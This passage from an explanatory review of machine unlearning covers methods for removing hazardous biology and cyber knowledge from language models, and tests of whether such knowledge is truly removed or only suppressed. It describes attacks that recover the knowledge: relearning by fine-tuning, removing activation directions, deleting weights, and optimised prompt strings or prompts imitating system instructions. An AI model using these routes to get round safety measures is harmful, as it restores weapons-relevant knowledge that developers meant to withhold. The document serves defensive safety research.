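BECON also makes the loss landscape harder for an attacker to cross by raising its condition number, the ratio of its sharpest curvature to its gentlest. When that ratio is high, the attacker has to take small steps to avoid overshooting in the sharply curved directions, which slows progress in the gently curved ones. Measuring curvature directly takes too much computation for a large model, so Nguyen and colleagues use gradients on small batches of harmful examples as a stand-in. They add one term that shrinks the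 smallest gradient and another that enlarges the largest.

BECON was added to the unlearning method NPO and tested on Zephyr-7B. After unlearning, the model answered about 26% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Relearning with three passes through the attacker's data raised the score to 51% with NPO alone, while the model with BECON stayed at 26%. When the attacker had 60 samples, the scores were 63% with NPO alone and 36% with BECON.

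A separate test on Llama-2-7B measured how long such protection lasts, though against general harmful requests rather than for weapons knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned protected models on harmful instructions and counted the share of malicious prompts that got a harmful response. After five epochs the share was 1.0% for BECON, 42.6% for TAR and 13.0% for RepNoise, a method that adds noise to the activations on harmful text. After 20 epochs BECON's share had risen to 27.5%, higher than RepNoise's 15.7%. By 100 epochs all three were between 52% and 56%. The TAR figures come from a rival's experiment, so they may not show the method at its best. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. The model also lost about four points on two reasoning tests.

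### Layered unlearning

When an attacker fine-tunes an unlearned model on part of the forget set, the rest of the knowledge often returns as well. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suspect that unlearning leaves the knowledge in place and adds a single inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses all of it. An attacker who disabled the inhibitor with one set of examples would then get everything back. They propose building several inhibitors that cover different parts of the forget set.

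The developer splits the forget set into *k* parts, F_1 to F_k, and unlearns in *k* stages. At stage *i* the developer applies an ordinary method, written U, to the weights from the stage before:

$$\theta_i = U\left(\theta_{i-1},\; F_1\cup\dots\cup F_i,\; R\cup F_{i+1}\cup\dots\cup F_k\right)$$

The second item in the brackets is what the model must forget at that stage, and the third is what it must keep. R is the ordinary retain set. The loss is whatever U uses, such as RMU's. With three parts, A, B and C, the model first forgets A while still answering questions about B and C, so it must develop an inhibitor specific to A. It then forgets A and B while keeping C, and finally forgets all three. An attacker who retrains the model on B should disable the inhibitors from the last two stages, which brings back C, but the first inhibitor should keep suppressing A.

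Qian and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B with a random three-way split of WMDP. After an attacker retrained the model on questions from C, it answered 43% of the questions in A correctly if the developer had used plain RMU and 26% if the developer had used layered RMU. When the attacker retrained on A instead, the model scored 45% on C with plain RMU and 50% with layered RMU, so the layered version protected slightly less well.

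The defence also weakened when the attacker used documents instead of multiple-choice questions. Relearning from the text for C raised the score on A to 36% with layered RMU and to 50% without layers. Qian and colleagues found that relearning from documents was the stronger attack only because their defence held up better against the questions.

An attacker who collects virology papers will probably draw from more than one part of a random split, and the method offers little protection once they have material from A. More parts would not necessarily help, because the model has to tell every pair of parts apart, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. Qian and colleagues also report that each stage needs careful tuning.

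### Minor components

Xiao and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why relearning works so quickly. When a model reads the forget set, its activations vary much more along some directions than others. Principal component analysis finds these directions and ranks them by variance. A few dominant components carry most of the variance, followed by a long tail of minor ones. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly shifts activations along the dominant components, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of that shift. They derive an approximate formula for the share of the change along component *k* that an attack reverses:

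$$\text{Recovery}_k \approx 1-\exp\left(-b\,\sigma_k^2\,T\right)$$

Here σ_k² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps and *b* is a positive constant. If an attack reverses 95% of the change along a dominant component, the formula predicts that it would reverse only about 3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. An attacker could in principle make up the difference with more relearning steps, but Xiao and colleagues argue that the signals for relearning along minor components differ between examples and tend to cancel out.

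Minor component unlearning, or MCU, therefore strips the dominant directions out of the activations before it computes the forget loss:

$$P(h) = h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h,\mathbf{v}_k\rangle\,\mathbf{v}_k$$

The vector **v**_0 is the direction of the average activation, **v**_1 to **v**_{K−1} are the top principal components, and ⟨h, **v**_k⟩ is the size of the activation *h* along **v**_k. The developer chooses K. When P is applied to RMU, the forget loss becomes the squared distance between P(h) and *c***u**.

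Xiao and colleagues also applied MCU to a method called MLP Breaking, which works on the part of each layer that seems to store many facts. If *h* is that part's current output and h_0 its original output, the forget loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_F}\left[\max\left(0,\frac{\langle h,h_0\rangle}{\|h_0\|^2}\right)\right]$$

The loss starts at 1 and reaches zero when the new output is at right angles to the old one. In some runs they added CIR, a technique that Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang published in 2025, which removes dominant directions from each proposed change to the weights. These are the biology results on Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 64.0% on WMDP and 65.1% on MMLU before unlearning:

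| Method | WMDP after unlearning | WMDP after relearning | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

MCU makes little difference by itself, and CIR accounts for most of the improvement in the last two rows. On the cybersecurity questions, adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR lowered the score after the relearning attack from 37.2% to 31.6%. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that the gap between the scores before and after the attack shrank from 17.0 points to 5.7. Part of that reduction comes from a higher score before the attack, 25.9% with MCU and 20.2% without it, so the 5.6-point drop in the post-attack score is the fairer measure of the gain.

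A control experiment supports the geometric explanation. When the researchers removed 32 random directions instead of the 32 dominant ones, the cybersecurity score after relearning was 37.6%, no better than without MCU. Their main tests cover only relearning, and they leave jailbreaks to future work.

### Distilling into a fresh network

The methods so far all start from weights that once held the knowledge. An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, suggests that reusing those weights makes the knowledge easier to relearn. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to forget, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the first model until its outputs matched the oracle's almost perfectly. Judged by its answers, it had forgotten Korean. Yet when they fine-tuned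 both models on Korean, the first relearned it far faster than the oracle learned it. A network that started from random weights and was trained to copy the oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle.

Distillation is this kind of copying, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. In unlearn-and-distil, the developer applies an ordinary unlearning method to the original model and then uses the result as the teacher for a student with random weights. The student's loss is:

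$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\right)\right]$$

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's, and it is zero when they agree. The average is taken over ordinary training text that needs no labels. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it has no obvious way to learn knowledge that the teacher holds but never uses. If the unlearning was poor and the knowledge still affects the outputs, the student can learn it.

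Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU, and on a second task where a model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The students resisted relearning better than models that had only undergone unlearning, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. RMU gave the weakest result on arithmetic, where it had already damaged the abilities it was supposed to preserve.

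Training a student from scratch costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version, called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and repairs them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

In this formula θ_suppressed is the set of weights after unlearning and N is random noise. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old network to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. These are different from the α and β in the earlier formulas. At α = 0 nothing changes, and when both are 1 the student starts from scratch. Larger values of α gave more resistance to relearning but needed more computing to repair the model. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing that retraining took and labels on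 only 0.01% of the training data.

Those figures come from models with about 100 million parameters and skills that are easy to separate. Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion parameters, to remove the knowledge that WMDP tests. It slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods balanced resistance to relearning and general ability about as well. The researchers attribute these results to too little distillation. They used text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data, compared with 20–35% in the small-scale tests, and they expect a company with its own data and computing power to do better.

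## Has the knowledge been removed or only suppressed?

Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment showed that a model can stop displaying an ability while its weights still make the ability easy to relearn. Other researchers have looked for the same pattern in models edited to forget hazardous knowledge. They mostly find that the knowledge comes back, but some of their tests may have taught the model part of the knowledge they were meant to uncover.

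### What removal means exactly

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by what someone could learn about a fact from the weights. Their example is the World Health Organization, which dates from 1948. Imagine a second world where the organisation began in 1949 and the model learned that date from its training data instead. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights in the two worlds do not differ in any predictable way. They will differ somewhat because training involves chance, but nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from. In symbols:

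$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

Y is the correct answer, θ is the set of weights after training, and U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a question with two equally likely answers, it ranges from 0 to 1 bit.

A low test score does not show that a model's weights hold no information about a fact. A model that always gave the wrong one of two dates would score 0%, but its weights would still hold the full bit of information needed to choose between them. Anyone who noticed the pattern could get the right date by taking the other one.

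This definition is about a fact, while the exact standard from privacy research is about documents. A model could meet the privacy standard and still retain the founding date if a document outside the forget set mentioned it.

Researchers can't check either standard directly on a large model, because retraining costs too much and measuring mutual information would require training many models in both imagined worlds. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that they rely on indirect measures instead. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), papers also define unlearning differently, which makes their tests inconsistent.

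### Retraining on some facts and testing the rest

Deeb and Roger's test needs a set of independent facts, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others. For example, Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and Pac-Man came out in 1980. The test has four steps:

1. The tester randomly splits the facts into two groups, T and V.
2. The developer unlearns both groups.
3. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on T.
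4. The tester measures how many questions about V the model answers correctly.

Fine-tuning on the facts in T can't teach the model the facts in V, because the two sets are independent. But if unlearning only gave the model a general tendency to avoid the right answers, training on T should weaken that tendency for V as well. A high score on V after fine-tuning therefore suggests that unlearning left those facts in the weights.

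Suppose a model answers 80% of four-choice questions about V correctly before unlearning and 35% afterwards. Retraining on T raises its score on V to 70%. Deeb and Roger calculate a recovery rate by dividing this score by what the original model gets after the same retraining. If the original model still gets 80%, the rate is:

$$\frac{70}{80}\approx 88\%$$

This figure treats lucky guesses as knowledge. A model that knew nothing would score 25% by chance, which would give a recovery rate of 31% rather than zero. Subtracting chance from both scores gives:

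$$\frac{70-25}{80-25}=\frac{45}{55}\approx 82\%$$

A model that can answer 73% of the questions and guesses on the rest will score about 80%, and one that can answer 60% will score 70%. The corrected figure therefore means that the retrained model can answer about 82% as many questions without guessing as the original could.

The correction matters more when the original score is low, as it often is on WMDP. If the original model scored 50% and the retrained one 44%, the raw rate would again be 88%, but the corrected rate would be 76%.

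### What the test found

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The first was RMU. The second, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The third fine-tunes the model on statements that present each wrong answer as true. They limited the unlearning so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

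Three of their datasets covered facts that the model had learned during pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP. Many WMDP questions overlap, so they discarded any that looked related and kept 785 of the 3,260. The forget set stated the facts in plain sentences, while the retraining and the final test used multiple-choice questions. In each run the attacker retrained the model on 628 questions, leaving 157 for the final test.

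The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods on all three datasets, but this is the raw figure, so the share of knowledge recovered is somewhat lower. The scores are averages of two runs, with a margin of error of up to about 5.5 percentage points, which is small compared with the recovery.

On the years dataset, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the material the model should have kept fell to 25%, but retraining still restored much of the forgotten knowledge. They also retrained the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

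They checked the method on a case where they knew the facts remained. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Unlearning didn't change the first half, so it must still have held those birthdays. The model's score on the birthdays it was supposed to forget fell to 35%, while it still got 82% of the others right. Retraining quickly raised the score on the forgotten birthdays to 83%.

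### The corrected birthday dataset

The birthdays came from Deeb and Roger's fourth dataset, which paired randomly generated names with random years. The model had to learn them by fine-tuning, since they appear nowhere else. The dataset also allows a check that is impossible with real facts, which is to retrain a model that has never seen any of the birthdays. After retraining on T, such a model scored at most 31.2% on V, so retraining alone taught it very little.

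In an early version of the paper, retraining also recovered the birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, the researchers found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. Once they fixed this, the recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but remained high for RMU. A recovery rate can't be lower than the score it is calculated from, so the models unlearned with the first two methods must have scored below 35% on V, close to what a model that had never learned the birthdays could get. Unlearning seems to have worked in these two cases.

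Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easier to reverse than those made by pretraining. Alternatively, the model may memorise each random birthday separately, with no connections that would help an attacker recover one from another. But the years of historical events also seem unconnected, and those were recovered. With only one dataset of this kind, it is hard to say which explanation is right.

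The result is another reason to be careful with evidence from TOFU, since models learn about its invented authors by fine-tuning too.

### Comparing unlearning with refusal training

If unlearning only suppresses knowledge, it may not be much better than training a model to refuse. Łucki, Wei and colleagues compared the two approaches on Zephyr-7B in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). They used the public RMU version, made another with NPO, and trained a third to refuse questions about the WMDP topics using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard post-training method. To look for knowledge behind the refusals, they recorded which of the four answer letters the model assigned the highest probability.

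The original model answered 64.4% of the biology questions correctly. The table gives the scores of the protected models after several attacks:

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing a direction from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
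| Deleting a small set of weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adding an optimised prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, which by design doesn't overlap with the hazardous material, restored nearly all of the RMU model's score. Fine-tuning on 1,000 such examples restored the full score for all three models.

Like the optimised prompt, two attacks that altered the model directly involved no further training. In one, Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the original and unlearned models, found the average direction in which unlearning had shifted them at each layer, and removed that direction from the activations as the model ran. The RMU model then did as well as the original. In the other, they deleted the weights that seemed most responsible for the loss of hazardous knowledge, which for RMU were 0.9% of the total. It is hard to see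 how either attack could work if the knowledge were gone.

RMU's design may explain this. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe such methods as flooding the model's activations with noise, which makes the knowledge harder to access. If the noise is removed, the later layers can use the knowledge that the earlier layers still hold.

RMU held up worse than refusal training against every attack in the table, and NPO held up better. NPO lost more general ability than RMU, with its MMLU score falling from 58.1% to 52.1%, though refusal training lowered the score more. RMU did better than refusal training in one other test, which tried to read the answers from the activations at each layer. The test's highest score was 31.8% for RMU and 48.2% for refusal training. Li and colleagues had relied partly on a similar test when they concluded that RMU removed knowledge.

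Li and colleagues designed RMU for a closed model, but these attacks require access to the weights. The attacks are therefore good evidence that the knowledge survived, but weaker evidence that RMU would fail in a model whose weights stay on a company's servers.

### Do the tests teach the answers?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many of these tests can't tell recovered knowledge from new knowledge. Three of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The team makes three main criticisms.

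Fine-tuning on supposedly unrelated questions can teach a model about the forget set. Feng and colleagues turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. They fine-tuned it on 100 to 500 questions and tested it on questions about other invented authors. Its score rose significantly, even though it had never encountered those authors. The questions probably contain patterns that help a model choose the right option without knowing the fact.

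The second criticism is about optimised prompts. The attack by Łucki and colleagues adds a string of 100 tokens to every question. A program finds the string by trial and error, looking for one that makes the model answer well. Feng and colleagues estimate how much information the string could hold. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, it can carry:

$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1{,}500\ \text{bits}$$

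Specifying the right letter for 55% of 1,300 four-choice questions takes:

$$1{,}300\times\log_2 4\times 0.55\approx 1{,}430\ \text{bits}$$

In principle, a string added to the prompt could contain the test answers. To show that a prompt can raise scores, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the answers. They then optimised a string on that copy and added it to the questions they gave the original model, whose score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

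This shows that a string could supply answers, but not that the earlier one did. Łucki and colleagues optimised theirs on only six questions, so the program had no obvious way to learn the answers to the other 1,267. The copy that Feng and colleagues used had been trained on all the answers. Feng and colleagues' string might instead have helped the small model use knowledge it already had.

The third criticism is harder to answer. A model's score on multiple-choice questions can differ a great deal depending on whether it gives a letter or writes out an answer. With the optimised string, the RMU model scored 53.9% when judged by its most probable letter and 26.3% when judged by its written answers. Models that relearned the knowledge through fine-tuning showed a similar gap, especially those unlearned with NPO. Someone trying to build a weapon needs explanations, so letter scores may exaggerate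 how much useful knowledge an attack recovers.

The answer format can also hide knowledge. In another test by Feng and colleagues, NPO seemed to work when the researchers looked only at answer letters, but it made correct written answers easier to extract than they had been from the original model. Feng and colleagues therefore say that tests may understate or overstate how well unlearning worked. They recommend that testers limit and report how much information an attack adds, and check several answer formats.

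Deeb and Roger designed their test to prevent the attack from teaching the answers, and the 31.2% control suggests that this worked for birthdays. Nobody could run the same control for the pretrained facts, because that would require a copy of Llama 3 that had never learned them. Patterns in the wording of the WMDP and MMLU questions could therefore account for some of the recovery. Deeb and Roger's final test also used letters, so the criticism about formats applies to it.

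Feng and colleagues say that, in the earlier paper, five examples from the retain set restored the RMU model's score to 62.4%, but those examples came from the forget set. The mistake makes little difference to the argument, since ten examples from the retain set restored the score to 61.6%.

### Recovery that adds little or no information

Several newer studies have recovered knowledge while giving the model little it could learn from. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with personal details such as postcodes. One unlearned model answered questions about them with nonsense and scored perfectly on forgetting. When the researchers limited the model to tokens that could appear in the kind of answer requested, many of the correct details reappeared. Knowing what a postcode looks like isn't enough to work out where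 a particular person lives, so the model must have retained some trace of the details.

Inc. Russia describes a study by two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap, of 23 models that had undergone unlearning in cybersecurity. On standard tests, the models seemed to have lost most of the knowledge. But for most of the questions they used to get right, 14 of them still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The researchers partly restored the knowledge by changing the behaviour of a few dozen of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons, or processing units. They found that some edits interfered with forming the answer, while others suppressed it in the last stages of processing. According to Inc. Russia, the study doesn't prove that removal is impossible.

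*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports tests of five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, using attacks that added no knowledge to the model. The attacks still recovered some of the facts the methods were meant to remove, often more easily through questions that linked several facts than through direct questions. A developer who tests a model only with direct questions could therefore miss much of the knowledge that remains.

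The most widely reported study of this kind, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), came from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It tested four unlearning methods (NPO, two of its relatives and RMU) on TOFU, using ordinary text prompts rather than fine-tuning. After models had unlearned 1% of TOFU's fictional authors, prompts written to draw the information out succeeded between 72.8% and 84.3% of the time on average, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% for a model that had not undergone unlearning.

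*AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* (何, 2026) reports that prompts claiming authority or imitating system instructions worked 86.6% of the time, while multiple-choice prompts worked 45% to 70% of the time. Questions in seven languages other than English rarely worked, with 33 leaks in 1,116 attempts, though *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* reports some recovery in German and Spanish.

A claim of authority contains no facts about an invented author, so the objection that the prompts taught the answers is weak here. The success rate is harder to interpret because it comes from another language model that judges how much information each answer leaks, which the researchers call an imperfect signal. A lenient judge might give some credit to plausible guesses, so the most useful comparison would be with a model that had never learned about the invented authors. The high rates also seem to conflict with the birthday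 result, where two methods apparently removed facts learned by fine-tuning. The studies used different methods and scored them differently, so both findings may be correct.

### Why the learning rate matters

An attacker who fine-tunes a model has to choose a learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Some defences work only when that rate is low. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retrained models protected by ten earlier defences on WMDP biology at several rates. They counted the steps until a model's score passed 60%. These are some of their results at the lowest and highest rates, with the highest 30 times the lowest:

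| Model | Score before attack | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 steps | 65.1% after 23 steps |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% after 510 steps | 63.1% after 46 steps |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% after 510 steps | 65.1% after 63 steps |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% after 510 steps | 65.0% after 33 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 61.8% after 66 steps |
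| No defence | 48.2% | 60.7% after 93 steps | 60.9% after 10 steps |

A tester who tried only the lowest learning rate would conclude that TAR almost completely prevents relearning, but at the highest rate it lasted 66 steps. None of the ten defences kept the score below 60% at every rate. Deeb and Roger had similarly found that RepNoise failed when they tried a wide range of learning rates. The ten don't include newer methods, such as the combination that Xiao and colleagues tested, which could be sturdier.

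Rosati and colleagues' results show that the defences offer little resistance, but they can't show on their own that the knowledge was only suppressed. One of the ten defences was a model from *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained on filtered data, and it also passed 60%, after 126 steps at the highest rate. It must have learned at least some of the knowledge during retraining. The other nine defences, applied to already trained models, took between 20 and 66 steps, as we would expect if they had left some of the knowledge in place. But the comparison is rough, because the filtered model has a different design and began with a higher score.

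A small recovery can also be misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) covers relearning attacks on four models after a range of unlearning methods. Sixteen of the unlearned versions regained more than 5 percentage points. Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU regained the most, about 28 points from a score near chance. Versions that unlearning had barely changed regained almost nothing because they had little to regain. Three versions of Llama-3.1-8B regained at most 1.2 points because unlearning had badly damaged the model. To interpret a low recovery, a developer has to know the model's scores before and after unlearning and whether it still works.

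Developers of new methods usually report improvements over older ones, and these reports need the same care. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), an attacker needed 820 steps to recover 90% of the original performance against the paper's new method, compared with 290 steps against NPO with a retain loss. The attacker had at most 50 examples and used the same learning rate on both models. Given the results for TAR, the new method would be worth testing at other learning rates.

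### The hole that removal might leave

Easy relearning might not mean that the facts were still there. Suppose an engineer could cut every fact about one virus out of a model and leave everything else alone. The model would still know about related viruses, laboratory methods and the vocabulary of the field. That knowledge would limit what the missing facts could be, so a small amount of text about the virus might be enough to restore them. The model would relearn the subject much faster than a model that knew no biology.

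One reader raised this objection to Deeb and Roger's test, using the example of a model that has lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. Roger doubted that the test was too strict. He replied that if a little fine-tuning can fill in the missing knowledge, we shouldn't be confident that a determined user, or a misaligned model trying to find the answer, couldn't do the same.

A fact has been removed from a model only if the weights no longer contain information about it. If someone could infer the missing fact from the gap it left, the weights would differ depending on what the fact was, so the information would still be there. If the gap gives no clue, retraining on unrelated facts can't bring the missing one back. For example, if the date of Pac-Man's release has been removed, teaching the model when Juan Carlos became king won't help it recover 1980.

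The objection is stronger when the facts are connected. A model that forgot the date of Juan Carlos's accession but remembered that he became king just after Franco's death, in November 1975, could work it out, and retraining might encourage it to do so. Facts about viruses have many more such connections than dates do, so a fast recovery on WMDP biology is weaker evidence of suppression than a fast recovery on the years dataset. The evidence is weaker still when the attacker trains on text about the hazardous topic, as Łucki and colleagues did with the five examples from the forget set. For a developer worried about misuse, though, it may matter little whether an attacker uncovers the knowledge or rebuilds it, if both take only a few minutes of fine-tuning.

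The test can also make the opposite mistake and miss knowledge the model still has. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that retraining on T would uncover nothing about V. A model that answers hazardous questions only when the prompt contains a secret password, and that resists fine-tuning, would also score low on V while holding all of the knowledge. A high score after retraining can therefore show that unlearning failed, but a low score can't prove that the information is gone.

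Skills are harder to test than facts. Deeb and Roger say their method can't be used for skills such as programming, because they are hard to divide into independent parts. Practising some programming problems makes a model better at others, whether or not it already had the ability. They had to discard the skill-based questions from WMDP for this reason. Much of what makes a model useful for a cyberattack is skill of this kind, so the strongest test of removal leaves out a large part of what misuse researchers would want removed.

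## Keeping the knowledge out during pretraining

The attacks on edited models all had the same advantage because the hazardous knowledge was in the network before anyone tried to remove it. O'Brien and colleagues noted that attackers had consistently undone earlier tamper-resistant safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and often fewer. They suspected that editing a trained model seldom changes its internal representation of a subject very deeply. The Korean experiment by Lee and colleagues supported this suspicion, since a network that had never learned Korean was slow to pick it up. If a developer keeps virology out of the training text, an attacker has to teach the model the subject rather than uncover it.

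The hard part of prevention is finding the hazardous text. Filters are judged by their recall and precision. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, so low recall leaves dangerous material in the training data. Precision is the share of removed documents that were hazardous, so a filter with low precision discards useful text. Setting a filter to remove more documents raises its recall but usually lowers its precision.

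### Training without dual-use biology

O'Brien and colleagues built a filter with two stages. They had a large language model extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, which gave them a blocklist of words such as "pathogen". A program then searched every training document for these words, which takes very little computing. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data. The rest went to a small classifier, which the researchers had trained on 198,184 labelled documents to tell dual-use biology from ordinary biology and other text. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

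They then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from random weights, each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens contained more scientific and instructional text than the first 500 billion. One model's data was unfiltered. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the main data and 9.36% of the final portion. For the "weak filter" model, they filtered the main data the same way but added the classifier for the final portion, which cut the share removed there to 4.96%. The classifier therefore affected only a small part of the training, and most of the filtering was a keyword search. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) put its precision at 44% for a recall of 98%, so more than half of the documents it removed were not ones the researchers wanted to remove.

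WMDP was a poor test for these models as it stood, because picking the longest answer to each biology question scores 46%, well above chance. The researchers discarded every question that three other models could guess from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version of 1,076 questions that never shows the model the options side by side and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. On this version the filtered models scored about as well as chance. On the 868 multiple-choice questions they did better than chance but clearly worse than the unfiltered model. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not fall.

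Up to this point, editing a trained model does about as well as filtering its pretraining data. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains the model until its activations on hazardous text are at right angles to the original ones. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the others.

The two approaches gave different results when the researchers fine-tuned the models. They made two passes through the WMDP biology forget set, which came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps, and took 17 hours on two specialised chips. The filtered models improved but still scored well below the unfiltered one, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that they resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best edited models. A second experiment gives better evidence of whether knowledge was removed or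 only suppressed. The researchers fine-tuned the same models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Unrelated text can't teach a model virology, so the edited models must have kept much of what they knew about it.

The 10,000-step figure depends on the attack. The researchers used one learning rate, and one of these models resisted for far fewer steps at the highest rate that Rosati and colleagues tried. The filter, the attack and the exam also all draw on the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can keep out a body of knowledge when they already have a good sample of the documents. Developers who want to keep out real hazards would have to find text that doesn't resemble the documents on any list they have.

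The models were also weak for their size. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP biology, and they did not train any of the models to hold a conversation. Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous documents that a user supplied.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to go further by teaching the model false biology instead of true biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set in two versions, one with subtle errors and one with glaring errors, and mixed the rewritten documents into the last stage of training. This didn't help, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because any biological text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

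Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than others. Two other groups had filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers can withhold facts about a virus because those facts are precise and appear in few documents. Rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost anywhere.

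### Anthropic's filter

In August 2025 Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a similar experiment with a less dramatic result. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary data and one on data filtered to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both models in a pair saw the same number of documents, so any gap between them wasn't due to the filtered model seeing fewer.

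The researchers compared six ways of spotting harmful documents, from a simple search for dangerous names to a prompt that asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each text. They had no labelled examples to score the methods on, so they generated some, using a model's answers to WMDP questions as harmful documents and its answers to ordinary science questions as harmless ones. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The Sonnet prompt got 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the job got 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used the small model for the first pass.

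When the Sonnet prompt was added as a second check on the documents the small model flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered data, even though the extra check should have helped. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the generated examples. A filter's classifier scores can therefore be misleading, and the only dependable test was to train a model on the filtered data.

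The small model alone gave the best filter. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each, while scores on general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant drop. Results in mathematics were noisier. Anthropic's headline of a 33% reduction measures the fall against what the unfiltered model scored above chance:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}=\frac{2.9}{8.7}\approx 33\%$$

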